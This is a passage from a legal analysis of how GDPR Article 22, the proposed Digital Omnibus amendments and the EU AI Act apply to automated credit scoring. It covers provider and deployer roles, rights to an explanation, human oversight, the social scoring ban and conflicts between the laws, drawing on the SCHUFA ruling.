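Member states resisted the new structure. The Council of the EU, which represents their governments, produced several drafts, the first of which was the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. In March, EDRi welcomed that draft's apparent removal of the changes to the "architecture of Article 22" in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, confirms that the next draft kept the prohibition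 and its limited exemptions.

These drafts retreat less than EDRi implied when it welcomed them. The text that the Council of the EU (2026) considered in May returns to a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but its recital 38 keeps the Commission's point that a company may automate a decision that a human could also take. The only limit it adds is that the company should choose the less intrusive of equally effective automated methods. The Council thus restored the form of the ban but kept much of the flexibility that companies would gain under the contract exception.

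Zanfir-Fortuna's reported comments on the ruling predate the proposal by almost two years. Both versions would keep automated decisions prohibited outside the three exceptions, so the core of her first claim would still hold. Neither version would make legitimate interest an exception.

EU ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. White's summary, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, covers personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22, which suggests that the article was no longer a main point of dispute. The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position, and Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that its members have tabled more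 than 1,000 amendments. Rudl expects Parliament to adopt a position in February 2027. The two institutions can negotiate a final text only after that, so the original Article 22 still applies as of December 2026.

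## How Article 22 and the AI Act apply to the same score

An agency that calculates its scores with artificial intelligence must follow the EU's AI Act as well as the GDPR. The Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and imposes strict duties on others, which it calls high-risk. *EU Digital Laws* (2026), a comparison by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, classes the Act as product safety regulation and the GDPR as a law that protects a fundamental right. In practice, the AI Act mostly governs how well a company builds and supervises a scoring system, while Article 22 of the GDPR governs whether the company may let that system decide about someone.

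### Who is responsible for what

Point 5(b) of Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. According to Recital 58, this is because such systems determine people's access to money and to essential services such as housing, electricity and telecommunications. The legislature thus assumed that credit scores in general have such an effect, while the Wiesbaden court had to establish this as a fact about SCHUFA's scores.

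The law firm William Fry reports that the European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk categories on 19 May 2026. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm, the draft defines the credit category broadly but excludes systems used only for marketing, customer service, monitoring existing loans or detecting financial fraud. Article 22 has no fraud exception, so a fraud score on which a bank draws strongly may be an automated decision under that article without being high-risk under point 5(b).

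The AI Act exempts some systems on the list from the high-risk label because they perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that this exemption never covers systems that profile people, and everyone in the SCHUFA case accepted that scoring is profiling. An agency therefore can't avoid the high-risk duties by arguing, as SCHUFA did about Article 22, that it only prepares someone else's decision.

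Suppose an agency trains a model, runs it on its own database and sells a bank a score for a loan applicant. Under the AI Act, the agency is the provider because it developed the system and the deployer because it uses it. Under the GDPR, it is a controller. The bank is a controller for its own lending decision but probably not a deployer. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives the example of a credit agency that deploys a system and shares the scores with a third party, which then decides on a loan, housing or a telecommunications service. Such a system is high-risk even though one company deploys it and another uses the score. If the bank instead licenses the model and runs it on its own applicants, the software company is the provider and the bank is both deployer and controller.

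According to a summary by AFME, a trade body for financial markets, the agency as provider must manage the quality of its data, document the system, make it accurate and secure, and put it through a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. As deployer, the agency must tell people that it uses the system on them, keep the logs, and assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. Even if the system passes the conformity assessment, the agency as controller still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, and also an exception under Article 22(2) if the bank draws strongly on the score.

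The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Its preamble gives late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states as the reasons. The duties will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected. Until December 2027, someone with a poor AI credit score will depend mainly on the GDPR.

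### Two rights to an explanation

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act gave no rights to people affected by AI systems, as AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) points out. But under *Article 86* of the final Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person can ask the deployer of a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

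Article 86 of the AI Act does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it can help an applicant who falls outside Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR because a loan officer actually made the decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so an applicant facing an automated decision would normally rely on the GDPR, as the customer did in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

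The rights to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act work well together when a bank runs the scoring model itself. They can leave a gap when the bank buys the score from an agency, because Article 86 covers only a decision "taken by the deployer on the basis of the output" of the system. If the bank's staff refuse a loan after weighing the score against other information, and the score played only a modest part, the applicant has no claim to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). Article 86 may not help her either, because the agency deployed the system, not the bank that took the decision. The Court of Justice closed a very similar gap in SCHUFA.

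A court could close this gap by treating the bank as a deployer too, because it uses the system's results. The bank's own lending software might also be a high-risk system. Reusing the Court's solution and calling the score itself the decision would be harder, since Article 86 distinguishes between a decision and the output behind it. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively. That aim is a good reason to prefer a broad reading, because applicants have no influence over which company runs the software.

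### Human oversight and the draft Act

A year before the SCHUFA ruling, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) compared the draft AI Act with the GDPR in *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*. The analysis draws on the 2022 report that Zanfir-Fortuna wrote with Barros Vale, but it is an FPF publication and not a statement of her own views. According to Michelakaki's *The GDPR and the AI Act Interplay*, Barros Vale presented the main points of the analysis at a closed roundtable in Brussels on 9 November 2022.

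FPF observed that the draft Act reached further than Article 22. The draft covered software that produces "predictions and recommendations", a description that fits credit scores well. Courts and data protection authorities had generally not treated such outputs as fully automated decisions. The draft's high-risk duties also applied even if a human took the final decision.

The SCHUFA ruling narrowed the gap by extending Article 22 to predictions on which the recipient draws strongly. A score that a bank treats as a minor factor still falls under the AI Act but not Article 22. FPF had also noted a gap in the other direction, since only Article 22 covers automation that involves no AI.

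Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. FPF also considered whether such oversight takes a system outside Article 22, which covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", and answered "not necessarily". The draft Act obliged providers to make oversight possible, but left it to the company using the system to ensure that someone exercised it.

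Giving a person the power to decide may not be enough. FPF concluded that the people who decide also need clear instructions or training on when to follow the system's recommendation. It cited a Portuguese decision about a university's exam-monitoring software and court cases about Dutch gun applicants and Austrian jobseekers.

At the roundtable, participants asked whether the oversight rules would make Article 22 useless. Some thought they would not, because the draft did not require companies using AI systems to put meaningful oversight in place. That argument is weaker now because Article 26(2) of the final Act requires these companies, which it calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

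FPF's conclusion still holds after the change, as the SCHUFA case shows. If the agency is the deployer, its own staff oversee the system. They can test the model for errors, watch for bias and shut it down without opening any applicant's file, so the agency would comply with the oversight rules while every score it sold remained solely automated. At a bank that runs its own model, the overseer and the loan officer may be the same person, and proper training under the AI Act would make it easier to show that a human decides.

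The final text also addresses some of FPF's other criticisms. Under Article 26(11), deployers must now tell people that a high-risk system is assessing them, which the draft did not require anyone to do. The legislature also dropped the draft's exemption for credit-scoring systems that small providers built for their own use, and added the one for fraud detection.

FPF suggested requiring providers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones, to help their customers comply with the GDPR, but this did not become law in that general form. FPF reasoned that a bank would struggle to explain a licensed model without the supplier's documentation, and that authorities were already demanding detailed explanations. In Austrian and Icelandic cases, authorities had ordered companies to disclose the variables behind credit or marketing scores, how these affected the score, and why a particular person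 had received it. The Act's documentation duties will help a bank that deploys a high-risk model, but will help much less if the bank only buys scores, because the provider owes its instructions for use to deployers.

### When a credit score becomes social scoring

The AI Act's bans already apply, including the ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c). The SCHUFA judgment has become part of that ban's official interpretation. The third post in the Future of Privacy Forum's 2026 series *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains how.

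The AI Act's ban on social scoring covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. Companies have had to comply since 2 February 2025, and fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

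The Commission issued guidelines on the AI Act's bans two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines cite SCHUFA's scores as an example of what may be an "evaluation" under the social scoring ban. They also count paying one's debts as social behaviour, so even an ordinary credit score meets part of the definition of social scoring.

Most credit scores fall outside the ban because of the data they use and their consequences. According to FPF, a lender may assess creditworthiness from relevant financial data if the resulting treatment is justified and proportionate. A score built on income and past repayments would normally be allowed. The guidelines' examples of possible breaches include a private credit agency that uses unrelated personal characteristics to score someone for a housing loan. Data such as a person's neighbourhood or phone model can predict repayment without having much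 to do with it, and the guidelines leave their use to case-by-case assessment. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive separately settles some of the hard cases by forbidding lenders to use sensitive data or data from social networks.

The ban can apply to the agency that produces a score even if a different company acts on it. The score doesn't have to be the only cause of the bad treatment, but it must play a sufficiently significant role. This resembles the "draws strongly" test, but the ban can apply earlier, because the system only has to be capable of producing the harmful result. The ban also covers public bodies. The guidelines' examples include welfare agencies that estimate fraud risk from a spouse's nationality or from social media activity, so the ban is relevant to systems like the French benefits fund's algorithm.

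The opening post of the Future of Privacy Forum's series *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* warns that complying with one law may not mean complying with the other. For example, KSV1870 had no exception under Article 22, though nothing in the reports of the Austrian case suggests social scoring. The warning also covers the reverse case, in which a score satisfies Article 22 but breaches the AI Act.

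### Which law prevails

Suppose an applicant explicitly consents to a mortgage score that an AI system calculates partly from her friendships and hobbies, and the lender refuses the loan because of the score. If her consent is valid, the decision meets an exception in Article 22(2) of the GDPR. The AI Act's ban on social scoring may still apply, because Article 5(1)(c) has no exception for consent. FPF asks which law prevails. Under Article 2(7), the AI Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, which FPF takes to mean that the GDPR has priority. FPF adds that nothing in Article 2(7) makes the AI Act a *lex specialis*, a specific law that displaces a general one. On that view, the GDPR might override the ban.

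The better answer is that the two laws don't conflict here. Under Article 22(2), the prohibition in paragraph 1 "shall not apply" in certain cases. This exception lifts only the GDPR's own ban and gives the agency no right to make the decision, so the AI Act can still ban the score. The agency can obey both laws by not producing it. The AI Act's ban also leaves all the applicant's rights and the agency's duties under the GDPR unchanged.

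The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has taken this approach to another law. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, and it also applies without prejudice to the GDPR. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the board states that the ban applies even if a platform has a proper legal basis and a valid derogation under the GDPR. Its report on the public consultation, EDPB (2026), records support for its view that the two laws rank equally and must be read compatibly. The guidelines do not bind courts and concern a different ban, but they address a problem with the same structure.

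FPF's main evidence for a real conflict is that data protection authorities have allowed some facial recognition systems and found fixable faults in emotion recognition. Those decisions show that the GDPR did not forbid the systems, but they don't establish a right to use them. An agency could also cite Article 1(3) of the GDPR, which bars restricting the free movement of personal data within the EU on data protection grounds. But if that provision or Article 2(7) overrode the AI Act's bans, companies could escape many of them simply by complying with the GDPR, which the legislature can hardly have intended.

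The case would be harder if another EU law expressly authorised an automated decision that the AI Act bans, because a court would have to reconcile two EU laws of equal rank. A national law such as Germany's section 37a doesn't raise this difficulty, because EU law takes precedence over it. The problem is smaller for social scoring, because recital 31 leaves room for lawful evaluations that serve a specific purpose. No court has yet ruled on such a conflict, but the ban will very probably prevail.

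### Overlap, conflict and the missing guidelines

Lenders complain instead that following both laws at once is confusing and expensive. Arnal (2025), in *Unfit for purpose?*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that the SCHUFA ruling and the AI Act impose overlapping and sometimes conflicting requirements. Arnal considers consent and contractual necessity unreliable legal bases for scoring under the GDPR and proposes one specific to the credit sector.

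Because the two laws overlap, an agency may face two impact assessments and two sets of records, besides the two rights to an explanation. Conflicts in which obeying one law means breaking the other are rarer. IAPP gives the plausible example that the logs required by the AI Act may contain personal data, which makes it harder to honour a request for erasure. Another conflict concerned discrimination, because a company may need data on ethnic origin to find out whether its model treats groups differently, but the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The AI Act's legal basis for bias testing was previously available only to providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments eased the conflict by extending it to deployers and to other AI systems.

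Arnal is more convincing on the legal basis, because the contract and consent exceptions fit an agency poorly. Germany has since adopted a national version of the idea in section 37a, but Arnal wants a harmonised solution rather than separate national laws. Arnal also points out that the AI Act's definition of an "AI system" is unclear for well-established statistical models, so authorities in different countries might classify the same scorecard differently. An agency whose scorecard fell outside the definition would avoid the high-risk duties but still have to comply with Article 22.

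The Commission and the EDPB have promised joint guidelines on how the two laws interact. The EDPB confirmed in its *109th Plenary meeting* that it was drafting them with the Commission's AI Office. The date has slipped repeatedly. Bertuzzi and Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year* that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the EU institutions' data protection supervisor, expected them in early 2026. In March, an EU official said that a draft would follow in the coming months without waiting for the pending amendments, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*. By early December 2026, the two bodies had apparently still not published a draft.

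EDPB legal officer Gintarė Pažereckaitė outlined the guidelines' contents at a conference in Dublin, according to Roccia in *A view from Brussels*. The guidelines will cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. They may also let companies combine the two impact assessments in one document, which would answer part of the complaint about duplication. Roccia does not mention Article 2(7) or the bank that buys a score without deploying the system, although the bank's situation could come up under transparency.
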